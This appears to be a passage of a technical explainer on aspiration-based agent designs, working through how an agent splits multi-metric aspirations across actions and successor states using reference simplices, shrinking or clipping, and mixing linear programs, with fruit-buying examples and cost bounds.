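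Local relative aspiration behaved as expected with the slot machines, where the average return rose linearly with λ. In the boat race, the relationship looked quadratic. In the empty room, the relationship was noisy, and the return dropped at λ = 1, where the agent should have been maximizing. Ordinary deep Q-learning was also unstable there, so the drop is weak evidence about the new rule.

Dumas added a setting that blends aspiration rescaling with a cruder rule, which subtracts each reward from the target. The blends closest to plain subtraction worked best. Subtraction can lead to infeasible targets and rescaling can't, but early in training the learned values were far too low for rescaling to work properly. The agent underestimated what was feasible and got stuck with a poor strategy as it stopped exploring. The tests may also have favored subtraction, because with exact values the two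 rules agree whenever an action has only one possible outcome, and Dumas describes no random outcomes in the boat race or the empty room.

A later variant supports the explanation about inaccurate values. Dumas first trained two agents, one with a low λ and one with a high λ, then used their values as the bounds. After 100,000 steps, both agents had settled on their final behavior in the slot-machine and boat environments, but their estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling performed as well as subtraction there, but it still performed poorly in the empty room. Dumas suspected that the low-λ agent had learned mostly about staying in the starting corner, while the high-λ agent had learned about the way to the exit, but he did not test this.

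Like the planning algorithm, this variant clips the aspiration to the bounds. Its target can change without retraining. In their 2025 correction, Dima and colleagues report that "preliminary results" with one metric suggest that an agent can learn the reference values it needs, but they give no figures. This appears to be the most recent public statement about a learned version of the method.

More recent work on learning with aspirations mostly pursues other aims. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) presents an agent that adjusts how widely it explores based on how far it is from its aspiration level. The suggested uses include power control and inventory management, where the aim is to keep supplies above a threshold, so exceeding it is not a failure. *Sat-EnQ* (2025) caps the values a Q-learner aims for at slightly more than it has recently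 achieved. This steadies the learning, but the cap rises as the agent improves, so it doesn't hold the agent to a fixed target.

*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) comes closer. Its agent should choose an action whose expected return is close to a requested value, and the paper distinguishes expected return from the luck of a single run. However, it values each action by assuming that the agent will then do as well as it reliably can. In the shopping example, walking would be worth six apples, the bus four and staying at home none, so no single action would match a request for 2.5. The aspiration-based agent can meet that request by taking the bus and then aiming for less at the market than it could get.

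## Several metrics: from an action's aspiration to its successors'

With several metrics, an interval no longer describes what the agent can reach. Dima and colleagues therefore keep the agent's aspirations in the region between the expected Totals of a few fixed policies. These policies also give the planner a simple way to meet the successor condition.

### Why exact feasible sets are unwieldy

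By Lemma 1 in the paper, F(s) is the convex hull of the non-randomizing policies' expected Totals. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove a similar result for discounted rewards in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, and Luo and Pappas (2026) prove one for long-run average rewards in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*.

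One way to use the lemma is to list all these policies, but with two actions in each of 20 states there are 2²⁰ policies, or about a million. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) gives an example in which every such policy has a different expected total.

Most of these Totals are not corners of the feasible set, so the problem is smaller than the number of policies suggests. Suppose an action leads to one of 20 equally likely shops, and the agent can choose between two purchases in each. The feasible set after this action generally has 40 corners with two metrics and 10,072 with five, and this is for a single action just before the end of an episode.

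Even with only two metrics, the feasible set of a longer process can have too many corners. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) constructs loop-free processes with n states in which the number of corners grows faster than any fixed power of n. The construction starts from road networks where each road has two costs, such as time and money. In such networks, the number of routes that are best for some exchange rate between the two costs was already known to be able to grow this fast. The paper turns each network into a decision process in which the agent chooses its next road and may end up in a red or a blue final state along the way. The probabilities of red and blue fall linearly with the two total costs of the route, so each route that is best for some exchange rate becomes a corner of the feasible set.

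Checking whether one particular target is feasible is much easier. The planner can treat the probability of visiting state s and taking action a there as an unknown x(s, a). These unknowns must be nonnegative, and the probability of entering a state must equal the probability of acting in it. The expected Total is linear in these unknowns, so a single linear program can find a policy that meets the initial aspiration or show that none exists. However, the solution is one policy with fixed action probabilities. An agent that wants to choose freely among several actions at each step has to know what it could still achieve after each of them.

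### Reference simplices

The planner picks d + 1 deterministic, memoryless *reference policies* π₁, …, π_{d+1}. For each one, it calculates the expected future Totals V_i(s) and Q_i(s, a) with the Bellman equations, working backwards from the terminal states. The *reference simplex* R(s) is the convex hull of the points V_i(s), and R(s, a) is the convex hull of the points Q_i(s, a). With two metrics, these are triangles. The planner needs to store only the corners of each simplex.

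Reference simplices can stand in for the feasible sets in the general scheme because they satisfy the two inclusions it needs:

R(s) ⊆ all points that lie in Σ p(a) · R(s, a) for some probability distribution p over the actions

R(s, a) ⊆ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( f(s, a, s′) + R(s′) ), summed over all s′

It is enough to check the corners, because the sets on the right are convex. For the first inclusion, suppose that policy π_i takes action a in state s. Then V_i(s) = Q_i(s, a), which is a corner of R(s, a). For the second, the Bellman equation says that

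Q_i(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( f(s, a, s′) + V_i(s′) )

and every V_i(s′) is a corner of R(s′). At terminal states all the corners are 0. An agent that holds an aspiration inside a reference simplex can therefore always split it into parts that lie inside the next reference simplices.

The argument depends on using the same policies in every state. If the planner picked an unrelated triangle inside each feasible set, an action's triangle could contain points that aren't averages of points in the successors' triangles. An agent aspiring to such a point would have no valid way to split its aspiration among the successors.

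Consider an agent that has to buy fruit, with apples as the first metric and oranges as the second. It takes a taxi that brings it to one of two shops with equal probability. At the apple shop it can get up to four apples or two oranges, or any mixture in between. At the orange shop it can get up to two apples or four oranges. The three reference policies buy nothing, only apples and only oranges. Their expected Totals are:

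| | Buy nothing | Only apples | Only oranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the apple shop | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 2) |
| At the orange shop | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| After choosing the taxi | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |

The last row is the average of the two rows above it, because the taxi ride itself has a Delta of zero.

The simplex leaves out some feasible Totals. An agent that buys apples at the apple shop and oranges at the orange shop gets two of each on average. That point, (2, 2), lies outside the triangle in the last row because none of the three policies adapts its purchases to the shop this way. The exact feasible set after the taxi ride is a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3), and the triangle covers three-quarters of its area.

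### Finding reference policies

The reference simplex at the start must contain at least one point of the initial aspiration. Suitable policies exist for any feasible point x, namely those in the lottery that SatisfIA rejected. Here, the agent uses the Totals of these policies as reference points instead of drawing one policy and following it.

Dima and colleagues search for the policies as follows.

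1. They choose a feasible point x in the initial aspiration and a random direction y.
2. They construct a policy backwards from the end of the episode. In each state it takes the action a for which the vector from x to Q(s, a) makes the smallest angle with y.
3. They calculate the policy's expected Total at the start. Once they have at least d + 1 such Totals, they check with a linear program whether x lies in their convex hull. If it does, the program identifies d + 1 policies that surround x, and the search ends.
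4. Otherwise, they take the unit vectors pointing from each Total found so far to x, use the average of these vectors as the new direction y, and return to step 2.

For example, suppose there are two metrics and the first policy's Total lies east of x. The next direction is then west. If the second policy's Total lies southwest of x, the average of "west" and "northeast" points roughly north. A third policy whose Total lies in that direction completes a triangle around x.

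Step 2 is a rule of thumb that compares the Total still to come with the same x in every state, although the agent may already have collected much of x by then. It uses only the direction of a Total and not its distance from x, so the reference policies need not be extreme. The earlier version in *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* used policies that each maximize a linear combination of the metrics.

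Because the search uses angles, it also depends on the units, so measuring money in cents instead of euros can lead to different reference policies. Dima and colleagues point out that the rest of the construction does not depend on the units, apart from certain safety criteria.

They could not prove a bound on the number of trials, so they tested the search on random tree-shaped processes. Each process had ten steps, with two actions per state and two possible successors per action, which gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, terminal states. The Deltas were random numbers between 0 and 1 in each metric, and the target was 5 in every metric. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics d from 1 to 8, and the average number of trials was below 2d + 1 for every d.

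The figure 2d + 1 is the expected number of trials if the policies' Totals lie in random directions from x. *A Problem in Geometric Probability* (Wendel, 1962) shows that the probability that k random directions fail to surround a point equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in k − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The number of trials therefore behaves like one plus the number of tosses needed to get d heads, which averages 2d + 1. This gives five trials for two metrics and 17 for eight.

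From these results Dima and colleagues conjecture that the number of trials grows linearly with d in sufficiently well-behaved random environments. They describe their trees as a kind of worst case, since with only two actions per state a policy often misses the direction it should take. The tests were easy in another respect, because the target was in the middle of the range (ten Deltas with an average of 0.5 add up to 5), with plenty of policies on every side. A target near the edge of the feasible set has few policies beyond it and may take many more trials. Python code for the agents is public in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Code for ADT2024 paper* (2024), which should make such cases easier to test.

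A slower search is certain to succeed. As long as x lies outside the convex hull of the Totals found so far, x lies further out than all of them in some direction. The policy that maximizes in this direction has a Total at least as far out as x, so this Total must be a new corner of the feasible set. There are finitely many corners, so the search ends, though it might go through many of them.

### Tracing a single point

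Suppose the agent has chosen action a and aspires to a single point e in R(s, a). It can write e as a weighted average of the corners,

e = Σ λ_i · Q_i(s, a)

where the weights λ_i are nonnegative and add up to 1. For each successor s′, it then takes the same weighted average of the successor's corners:

ρ(e) = Σ λ_i · V_i(s′)

Each successor has its own *tracing map*, the affine map that sends each corner of the action's simplex to the matching corner of the successor's simplex. With a single metric, each simplex is an interval, and the map keeps the aspiration at the same relative position.

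The successors' aspirations average back to e, because the weights are the same whatever happens:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( f(s, a, s′) + ρ(e) ) = Σ λ_i · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( f(s, a, s′) + V_i(s′) ) = Σ λ_i · Q_i(s, a) = e

In the fruit example, suppose the agent aspires to (1, 1), meaning one apple and one orange, after choosing the taxi. This point has a weight of 1/3 on each corner, so the agent aspires to (4/3, 2/3) at the apple shop and (2/3, 4/3) at the orange shop. It gets more of whichever fruit the shop has plenty of, and the two aspirations average to (1, 1).

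A simplex can also collapse, meaning that its corners no longer span the full number of dimensions. For example, if every successor of an action is terminal, all the reference policies have the same expected Total after that action, and the simplex is a single point. The corners can also lie on a line, as in the apple market with money as a second metric. Every pack there contains three apples and costs three euros, so the reference simplex at the market is at most a segment from (3, 3) to (6, 6), whichever reference policies the planner uses.

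If the action's simplex has collapsed, several sets of weights can reproduce the same e, so the tracing map is not unique. The agent may choose any of these sets, as long as it uses the same one for every successor, because the calculation above relies only on the weights reproducing e. If only a successor's simplex has collapsed, the weights are still unique, but the map sends several points to the same point. At a terminal state, it sends every point to 0.

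### Why tracing fails for larger sets

With several metrics, applying the tracing map to every point of an aspiration set can violate the successor condition. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* proposed this method, which does work for intervals.

Suppose the agent in the taxi aspires to two pieces of fruit in total, with at least half an apple and half an orange on average. Its action-aspiration is then the segment from (0.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 0.5). The tracing map for the apple shop multiplies apples by 4/3 and oranges by 2/3, and the map for the orange shop does the reverse. The two traced segments are:

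- from (2/3, 1) to (2, 1/3) at the apple shop
- from (1/3, 2) to (1, 2/3) at the orange shop

The scheme only guarantees that the agent's expected Total at each shop lies somewhere in that shop's aspiration, so the successor condition has to cover every combination of points from the two aspirations. If the agent chose matching points, their average would lie on the original segment. But it could choose (2/3, 1) at the apple shop and (1, 2/3) at the orange shop. These average to (5/6, 5/6), which is only 5/3 pieces of fruit instead of two.

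The two maps tilt the segment in different directions. The sum of two segments that are not parallel is a parallelogram, and the original segment is only its diagonal. With a single metric, an interval cannot tilt, so the tracing map only changes its length.

### Shifting and shrinking

As in the one-metric case, Dima and colleagues trace only the center of the aspiration, so the set keeps its orientation. They take the average of its corners as the center, x. Subtracting x from every point gives the shape of the aspiration, E′, so the action-aspiration is x + E′. At each successor, the agent places a copy of this shape around the traced center, giving ρ(x) + E′. These copies average to

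Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( f(s, a, s′) + ρ(x) + E′ ) = x + E′

because the traced centers average to x and weighted averages of a convex set with itself give back the same set.

For the segment in the example, the copies are centered at (4/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 4/3). The first runs from (5/6, 7/6) to (11/6, 1/6) and the second from (1/6, 11/6) to (7/6, 5/6). Each fits inside its shop's triangle. The agent now aims for two pieces of fruit at either shop, so it gets two on average whichever point it picks in each copy.

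A copy does not always fit. Suppose the agent instead aspires to between 0.5 and 1.5 apples and between 0.5 and 1.5 oranges. This square fits into the taxi's triangle, with its corner (1.5, 1.5) just touching the edge. At the apple shop, one orange takes the place of two apples, so a purchase of a apples and o oranges is feasible only if a + 2o ≤ 4. The copy's upper right corner would be at (11/6, 7/6), where a + 2o is 25/6, slightly more than 4.

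The agent therefore scales the copy down around its center until it fits. If h is half the side of the square, the condition at the critical corner is

(4/3 + h) + 2 · (2/3 + h) ≤ 4

which gives h ≤ 4/9. The original square has h = 1/2, so the agent shrinks the copy by a factor of 8/9. By symmetry, the factor at the orange shop is the same. The two smaller squares average to the square from 5/9 to 13/9 in both metrics, which lies inside the original aspiration.

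In general, the agent uses the largest factor r between 0 and 1 for which ρ(x) + r · E′ lies in R(s′). Such a factor always exists, because with r = 0 the copy is just the traced center, which is in the simplex. The factors may differ between successors. If r̄ is their average, the average of the copies is x + r̄ · E′, which lies inside x + E′ because r̄ is at most 1 and E′ contains 0. The successor condition therefore holds for any action-aspiration inside R(s, a).

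The rule is simple because it treats each successor separately. But it can't make up for space lost at one successor, even if another has room to spare. Other valid splits can use that room.

### Shrinking or clipping

The supplement to the paper describes clipping as an alternative. The agent places the full-sized copy at the traced center and cuts off whatever lies outside the simplex:

E(s′) = ( ρ(x) + E′ ) ∩ R(s′)

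This also meets the successor condition, because the clipped copies are subsets of the full copies. The clipped copies are never empty, since each contains its traced center.

At the apple shop, clipping removes a small triangle at the upper right corner of the square and keeps 143/144 of its area. Shrinking the square to 8/9 of its side length keeps 64/81, or about 79 percent. The clipped set always contains the shrunken one, because both have the same center and the shrunken copy lies inside the full copy. If the full copy already fits, the clipped and shrunken sets are the same.

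However, clipping changes the shape. The square at the apple shop becomes a pentagon because the cut replaces one corner with two. Its center, the average of the corners, moves towards the cut, from (4/3, 2/3) to (1.4, 0.75). The same happens in mirror image at the orange shop, so the two new centers average to (1.075, 1.075) instead of (1, 1). The expected Total remains inside the original square, but an agent that keeps aiming for the center of its aspiration aims slightly too high. With shrinking, the successors' centers always average back to the center of the action-aspiration.

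The main disadvantage of clipping is that the sets become more complicated. Each round of clipping can add up to d + 1 flat faces, and the planner then has to recompute the corners. This isn't serious in two dimensions, where a polygon has as many corners as edges. But a six-dimensional box starts with 12 faces and 64 corners, and ten rounds of clipping can bring it to 82 faces and up to 82,082 corners. With shrinking, the aspiration keeps the same shape throughout the episode, so the agent only has to store its center and a scale factor.

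The agent can also either shrink or clip when it derives action-aspirations from its state-aspiration. It moves a copy of the state-aspiration towards the action's simplex and then makes it fit. In the shrinking variant, the agent chooses the position along the path that allows the largest copy, taking the nearest if several tie. In the clipping variant, it stops as soon as the rear of the copy, measured along the line through the center, enters the simplex, or earlier if the center would otherwise leave the simplex on the far side. It then cuts off any part of the copy outside the simplex.

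Dima and colleagues say that clipping produces strictly larger aspiration sets than shrinking. That need not be true for actions, because the two variants can stop in different places. Suppose the state-aspiration is a square with side 1 around (0, 0), and the action's simplex is a triangle with corners (1, 0), (11, 5) and (11, −5), which widens away from the square. Clipping moves the square's center to (1.5, 0), where its left edge touches the triangle's tip, and keeps the half of the square that lies inside the triangle. Shrinking moves the center further, to (2.5, 0), where the whole square fits without being shrunk. The shrinking variant keeps the larger set here, but this set is further from the original aspiration, so the agent may have to give more probability to actions that pull the average back.

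### What the calculation costs

In the successor split with shrinking, finding the largest factor r takes the most computation. This is a linear program with r as its only unknown. If the action-aspiration has k corners, the program has k(d + 1) constraints, because each corner must lie on the correct side of each of the d + 1 faces of the successor's simplex.

Dima and colleagues base their cost estimates on a result by Vaidya (1989) in *Speeding-up Linear Programming Using Fast Matrix Multiplication*. It bounds the number of arithmetic operations for a linear program with m constraints and n unknowns by a constant times

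(m + n)^1.5 · n · L

where L measures how many digits the numbers in the problem have. With one unknown and k(d + 1) constraints, the cost per successor is at most proportional to (k · d)^1.5 · L. This also covers the cost of tracing the center. If the aspiration is a simplex, k is d + 1 and the bound grows with the cube of the number of metrics.

Because r is the only unknown, the planner doesn't need a linear program. It can calculate how large r can get before each corner crosses each face, then take the smallest of these values.

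The number of corners can itself be a problem. A box has 2^d corners, so an aspiration that sets a separate range for each of ten metrics has 1,024. The bound is then exponential in d, although it is polynomial in d and k together. For a box, the planner can avoid this because only the corner furthest out in the direction of each face matters, and it can find that corner by choosing the upper or lower end of each metric's range separately.

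During an episode, the agent needs the aspiration only for the successor it reaches, so it calculates one successor aspiration per step. The planner does more work beforehand because it calculates the corners of the reference simplices for every state and action. For a given set of reference policies, this work grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of state, action and successor. The search adds one backward pass through the process for each policy it tries, or about 2d + 1 passes if the results for random trees hold here too. Dima and colleagues expect clipping to take more computation than shrinking, but they have not analyzed it formally.

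## Several metrics: from a state's aspiration to its actions'

Before the agent can pass an aspiration on to a successor state, it has to choose an action and an aspiration for that action. With one metric, it needed one action at or below its aspiration and one at or above it. This doesn't carry over to several metrics, because there is no "below" or "above" and two actions are usually not enough to make the average match the aspiration. Dima and colleagues therefore use the corners of the state's reference simplex as directions. Their Algorithm 2 picks one action in the direction of each corner, adds one more action of any kind, and calculates how often to take each.

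Suppose an agent walks past two fruit stalls, one after the other. At each stall it can buy nothing, three apples or three oranges, and the metrics are the numbers of apples and oranges. The three reference policies buy nothing, only apples and only oranges. At the second stall, the reference simplex is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3). At the first stall it is twice as large, with corners (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6). Each action at the first stall has the second stall's triangle as its own reference simplex, moved by whatever the agent has just bought:

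| Purchase at the first stall | Corners of the action's reference simplex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3) |
| Three apples | (3, 0), (6, 0), (3, 3) |
| Three oranges | (0, 3), (3, 3), (0, 6) |

The user asks for an average of 1.5 to 2.5 apples and 1.5 to 2.5 oranges, which is a square with side 1 around (2, 2). The three small triangles fill the corners of the large one and leave a gap in the middle, where the square lies. The square touches only the triangle for buying nothing, at the point (1.5, 1.5). None of the three purchases can satisfy the whole aspiration, so the agent has to randomize.

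### Actions in every direction

The agent considers the line segment from the center x of its state-aspiration E to each corner V_i(s) of the state's simplex. The *directional set* A_i contains every action whose reference simplex meets the i-th segment. The agent can move its expected Total from x straight towards corner i by taking such an action and then aiming for a suitable point.

In the example, the segment from (2, 2) to (0, 0) enters the buy-nothing triangle at (1.5, 1.5) and misses the other two triangles. The segment to (6, 0) enters the apple triangle at (3, 1.5), and the segment to (0, 6) enters the orange triangle at (1.5, 3). Each directional set therefore contains exactly one action. With more actions, the sets often overlap, and an action whose simplex contains x belongs to all of them.

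A directional set A_i is never empty, because it always contains the action that the reference policy π_i takes in s. V_i(s) is a corner of that action's simplex and also the far end of the segment, so the simplex and the segment share at least that point.

### Drawing the candidates

Next, the agent draws d + 2 *candidate actions*. It draws one from each of the d + 1 directional sets and one, the *free candidate*, from the set of all actions. It can draw at random or by any criterion the designer chooses, and it can draw the same action more than once.

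The earlier version, in *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, had no free candidate. Its agent chose only among the d + 1 directional candidates, so it could never take an action whose simplex missed every segment. Suppose the first stall also sells a mixed bag of three apples and three oranges. Its triangle has corners (3, 3), (6, 3) and (3, 6), and none of the three segments touches it. This agent would never buy the bag, even though the user wants both kinds of fruit. In the later version, the agent can draw the bag as its free candidate.

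### Fitting a copy into each simplex

The agent gets an action-aspiration for each candidate action by shifting and shrinking a copy of its state-aspiration. It shifts the copy towards the corner V_i(s) for a directional candidate, and towards the center of that action's simplex for the free candidate.

Let v be the point towards which the copy moves, and let E′ = E − x be the shape of the aspiration. The action-aspiration then has the form

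x + ℓ · (v − x) + r · E′

where r is the size of the copy relative to the original and ℓ measures how far the copy has moved. One linear program finds the largest r that fits at some ℓ ≥ 0, and a second finds the smallest ℓ for that r. The designer can also set an upper limit on r, called r_max(s), so that the agent shrinks its aspiration more than it has to.

With r_max(s) = 1, full-sized squares fit into all three triangles in the example. For buying three apples, the square fits with its center anywhere between (3.5, 1.25) and (4, 1), and the agent uses (3.5, 1.25) because it is nearer. For buying three oranges, the center is (1.25, 3.5), and for buying nothing it is (1, 1).

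Suppose the agent draws the apples as its free candidate. It then moves this copy towards the center of the apple triangle, (4, 1), which happens to lie on the segment from (2, 2) to (6, 0). The apples therefore get the same aspiration as they would as a directional candidate, though in general the two aspirations can differ.

### Mixing the candidates

The agent still needs probabilities p₀, …, p_{d+1} for its candidates, with p₀ belonging to the free one. It finds them with a linear program:

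maximize p₀, subject to Σ p_i · E(a_i) ⊆ E

where the probabilities must be nonnegative and add up to 1. The constraint is the action condition from the general scheme. It may not look linear, but a polytope is the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality for each of its faces. Because all the copies have the same shape, each corner of the mixture is the weighted average of the matching corners of the copies. The program requires every such corner to satisfy every inequality.

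In the example, a mixture of full-sized squares is itself a full-sized square, so it lies inside E only if its center is exactly (2, 2). The agent must therefore buy nothing with probability 3/11, apples with probability 4/11 and oranges with probability 4/11. The average number of apples it aims for is then

3/11 · 1 + 4/11 · 3.5 + 4/11 · 1.25 = 2

and the same goes for oranges. Once it has drawn an action with these probabilities, the agent stores the matching action-aspiration and carries the action out.

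Only these probabilities work for the three original purchases, so they stay the same whichever of the three the agent draws as the free candidate. If the agent draws the mixed bag instead, the full-sized copy for the bag is centered at (3.5, 3.5). The agent can balance it by sometimes buying nothing, so it buys the bag with probability 2/5 and nothing with probability 3/5.

### Why the program always has a solution

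Dima and colleagues prove in their Lemma 2 that suitable probabilities always exist. It is enough to find one valid mixture of the directional candidates, because p₀ can be zero.

Each directional candidate's aspiration lies inside a full-sized copy of E shifted by z_i = ℓ_i · (V_i(s) − x). If one of the ℓ_i is zero, that candidate's aspiration lies inside E itself, and the agent can take this action with certainty. The published proof assumes that every copy has moved, so it does not cover this case.

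Now suppose that every ℓ_i is positive. The center x lies in the state's reference simplex, so it is a weighted average of the corners. In other words, there are nonnegative weights λ_i that add up to 1 and satisfy

Σ λ_i · (V_i(s) − x) = 0

Let the agent choose each directional candidate with a probability proportional to λ_i / ℓ_i. Then the movements cancel out, Σ p_i · z_i = 0, and therefore

Σ p_i · E(a_i) ⊆ Σ p_i · (E + z_i) = E + Σ p_i · z_i = E

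The first equality holds because E is convex. This completes the proof.

At the fruit stall, (2, 2) is the center of the large triangle, so each λ_i is 1/3. The copy for buying nothing has moved halfway to its corner, and the other two have moved three-eighths of the way to theirs. The probabilities are therefore in the ratio 2 : 8/3 : 8/3, or 3 : 4 : 4, as before.

The argument works for any choice of actions from the directional sets, because the corners surround x and the agent can always correct a movement towards one corner by moving towards the others. The agent can therefore use any method to draw its candidates and still keep the guarantee.

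### What the free candidate costs

If the free candidate's simplex contains the whole state-aspiration, the copy does not have to move and the agent takes the action with certainty. Otherwise the copy moves to one side, and the agent must give some probability to other actions that bring the average back.

When the free candidate is extreme, the agent must give a lot of probability to other actions to balance it. Suppose the first stall also sells apples in bags of six, and the agent draws such a bag as its free candidate. The bag's copy is centered at (6.5, 1.1). Even with the most efficient balancing, the agent can buy the bag only about 16 percent of the time. It buys nothing 44 percent of the time and oranges 39 percent of the time, so it usually buys no apples at this stall.

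The counterweights also matter for safety. Even if the agent drew its free candidate because it seemed especially harmless, it takes one of the counterweights instead with probability 1 − p₀, and it has less choice in selecting those. It can use the same criterion when it draws from the directional sets, but a directional set may contain only the action that the reference policy would take. Maximizing p₀ reduces this problem but does not remove it.

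### Shrinking on purpose

The agent can make its free candidate more likely by shrinking the copies more than necessary. A mixture of smaller copies is smaller, so it no longer has to be exactly in the middle of the state-aspiration, and the agent can shift it towards the free candidate.

If apples are again the free candidate and r_max(s) = 1/2, each copy is a square with side 1/2. These copies need less room, so they don't have to move as far. Their centers are now (1.25, 1.25) for buying nothing, (3.25, 1.375) for apples and (1.375, 3.25) for oranges. The center of the mixture may be up to 1/4 away from (2, 2) in each metric, and the linear program moves it to (2.25, 1.75). The agent now buys apples with probability 0.49 instead of 0.36, nothing with probability 0.29 and oranges with probability 0.22.

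But it arrives at the second stall with a smaller aspiration. The next table shows both effects, assuming the agent bought apples at the first stall. The last column gives the probability of buying apples again if they are also the free candidate at the second stall.

| Side of the copies | Probability of apples at the first stall | Apples still wanted | Oranges still wanted | Highest probability of apples at the second stall |
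|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0 to 1 | 0.75 to 1.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.71 | 0.43 | 0 to 0.71 | 0.97 to 1.68 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.13 to 1.63 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.67 | exactly 0 | exactly 1.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent has shrunk its aspiration to a single point. This gives it the most freedom at the first stall and none at the second, where it has to toss a fair coin between buying oranges and buying nothing. Shrinking the aspiration has an even larger effect on buying nothing at the first stall. If that is the free candidate, its probability rises from 0.27 with full-sized copies to 0.53 with half-sized ones. It reaches 1 with single points because the triangle for buying nothing touches the original square at (1.5, 1.5).

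Even with single points, the linear program finds the highest p₀ only for the aspirations it is given. The agent could buy apples with probability 5/6 if it aspired to (3, 1.5) after buying them and to (0, 2) after buying nothing, since the average would be about (2.5, 1.58). But the agent never considers this split, because the fitting rule moves each directional copy straight towards a corner and only as far as necessary.

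A *shrinking schedule* sets r_max(s) for each state and so determines how the agent spreads its freedom over the episode. Without one, the aspiration keeps its full size for as long as it fits. In an episode like the fruit errand, it then collapses at the last step, when each action has only one possible outcome. If the agent shrinks to a point at the first step, it has to hit an exact value at every step after that. Dima and colleagues suggest a schedule in between:

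r_max(s) = (1 − 1/T(s))^(1/d)

where T(s) is the number of steps remaining. The volume of a d-dimensional set changes with the d-th power of its size, so this schedule multiplies the volume by at most 1 − 1/T(s) in each step. In an episode of ten steps, the factors are 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and so on. The aspiration thus loses a tenth of its original volume per step, provided that it doesn't have to shrink faster in order to fit. At the last step r_max is 0, and the aspiration becomes a point.

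With two metrics and two steps remaining, as at the first fruit stall, r_max is the square root of 1/2, or about 0.71 (second row of the table).

The schedule does not affect the guarantee, because the proof of Lemma 2 works for copies of any size up to the original's.

### A run on a grid

Dima and colleagues illustrate the schedule with a video of one episode. The agent starts in the middle of a 5-by-5 grid and has ten steps. In each step, it moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. Each square has two numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent receives the two numbers of the square it moves to as its Delta.

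The video shows the aspiration for the whole episode, which is what the agent has already received plus what it still aspires to. Each action the agent draws may move this aspiration towards one of the corners. These movements balance out across the possible draws, but in a single episode they can add up and carry the agent away from its original target. In the recorded episode, the aspiration shrank smoothly to a point inside the initial square.

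At the end of an episode nothing remains to aspire to, so this point is the Total the agent received. The guarantee covers only the average over many runs, so the run went better than the guarantee requires. At the two fruit stalls, for example, no single episode can end inside the aspiration, because fruit comes in threes and the user wants between 1.5 and 2.5 of each kind.

Dima and colleagues credit the schedule with avoiding drift "in this case". One run can't show how often this happens, and it is hard to tell how much the schedule contributed without a run on the same grid under another schedule.

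### What a step costs

Let k_v be the number of corners of the state-aspiration, k_c the number of its faces and |A| the number of actions. Proposition 2 in the paper bounds the cost of choosing an action and its aspiration by a constant times

( k_v^1.5 · d^2.5 · |A| + (k_v · k_c)^1.5 · d ) · L

where L again measures how many digits the numbers have. If the aspiration is a simplex, this simplifies to d⁴ · |A| · L. Doubling the number of actions then doubles the bound, and doubling the number of metrics multiplies it by 16.

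The first term covers searching for directional sets and fitting copies, and it allows for a copy for every action in every direction. This bound is loose for an agent that draws its candidates first, because that agent needs only d + 2 copies. It is more realistic for an agent that compares the action-aspirations of all actions before it draws.

The second term comes from the mixing program, which has d + 2 unknowns and one constraint for each combination of a corner and a face. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners and 20 faces, so the program has 20,480 of these constraints, plus a few that keep the probabilities valid.

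Here too, all that matters is how far each copy extends in the direction of each face. In each direction, the mixture's extent is the weighted average of the copies' extents, so one constraint per face is enough, or 20 for the box. This also works for clipped copies, which have no matching corners because their shapes differ.

### Calculating all the probabilities at once

Algorithm 2 draws its candidates first and then calculates the probabilities for that particular draw. This is enough for acting, but it doesn't give the overall probability of each action. The agent needs these overall probabilities to predict its own later behavior, for example to estimate how much the Total will vary.

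It could solve the mixing program for every possible combination of candidates, but there are up to |A|^(d+2) of them. With ten actions and two metrics, this would mean as many as 10,000 linear programs for a single state and aspiration. In the supplement, Dima and colleagues describe a variant that needs only one:

1. The agent chooses a probability distribution over the actions in each directional set, and another over all actions for the free candidate.
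2. It calculates the action-aspiration of every action in each set, and then the average aspiration for each set under the chosen distribution.
3. It solves the mixing program for these d + 2 averages, again maximizing the weight of the free candidate.
4. It multiplies each action's probability within a set by the weight of that set, and adds up the results for actions that belong to several sets.

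The program still has a solution, because all the copies for one directional set, and therefore their average, have moved towards the same corner. The amount of computation still grows only linearly with the number of actions, as in the original version.

The two versions can behave differently. Suppose the first fruit stall sells the mixed bag, the agent uses full-sized copies, and it picks its free candidate by tossing a fair coin between the mixed bag and buying nothing. In the original version, the agent balances each result of the coin toss separately. If the coin selects the mixed bag, the agent buys it with probability 2/5 and otherwise buys nothing. If the coin selects buying nothing, the agent buys nothing with probability 3/11, only apples with probability 4/11, and only oranges with probability 4/11. Overall, it buys the bag a fifth of the time, and apples or oranges alone more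 than a third of the time.

In the variant, the agent first averages the two free copies. Their centers are (3.5, 3.5) and (1, 1), so their average is centered at (2.25, 2.25), close to the target. A weight of 1/5 on buying nothing corrects the remaining difference. The agent now buys the bag two-fifths of the time, nothing three-fifths of the time, and never apples or oranges alone. Both versions meet the action condition, but in the variant the agent relies less on the directional candidates because the free ones balance one another.

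## How much freedom a split leaves, and how it affects the spread of outcomes

An agent can usually meet a target in many ways, which can lead to very different outcomes even if they have the same average. Counting dimensions gives a rough measure of how much choice the agent has. The spread of outcomes depends on which splits it picks.

### Counting successful policies

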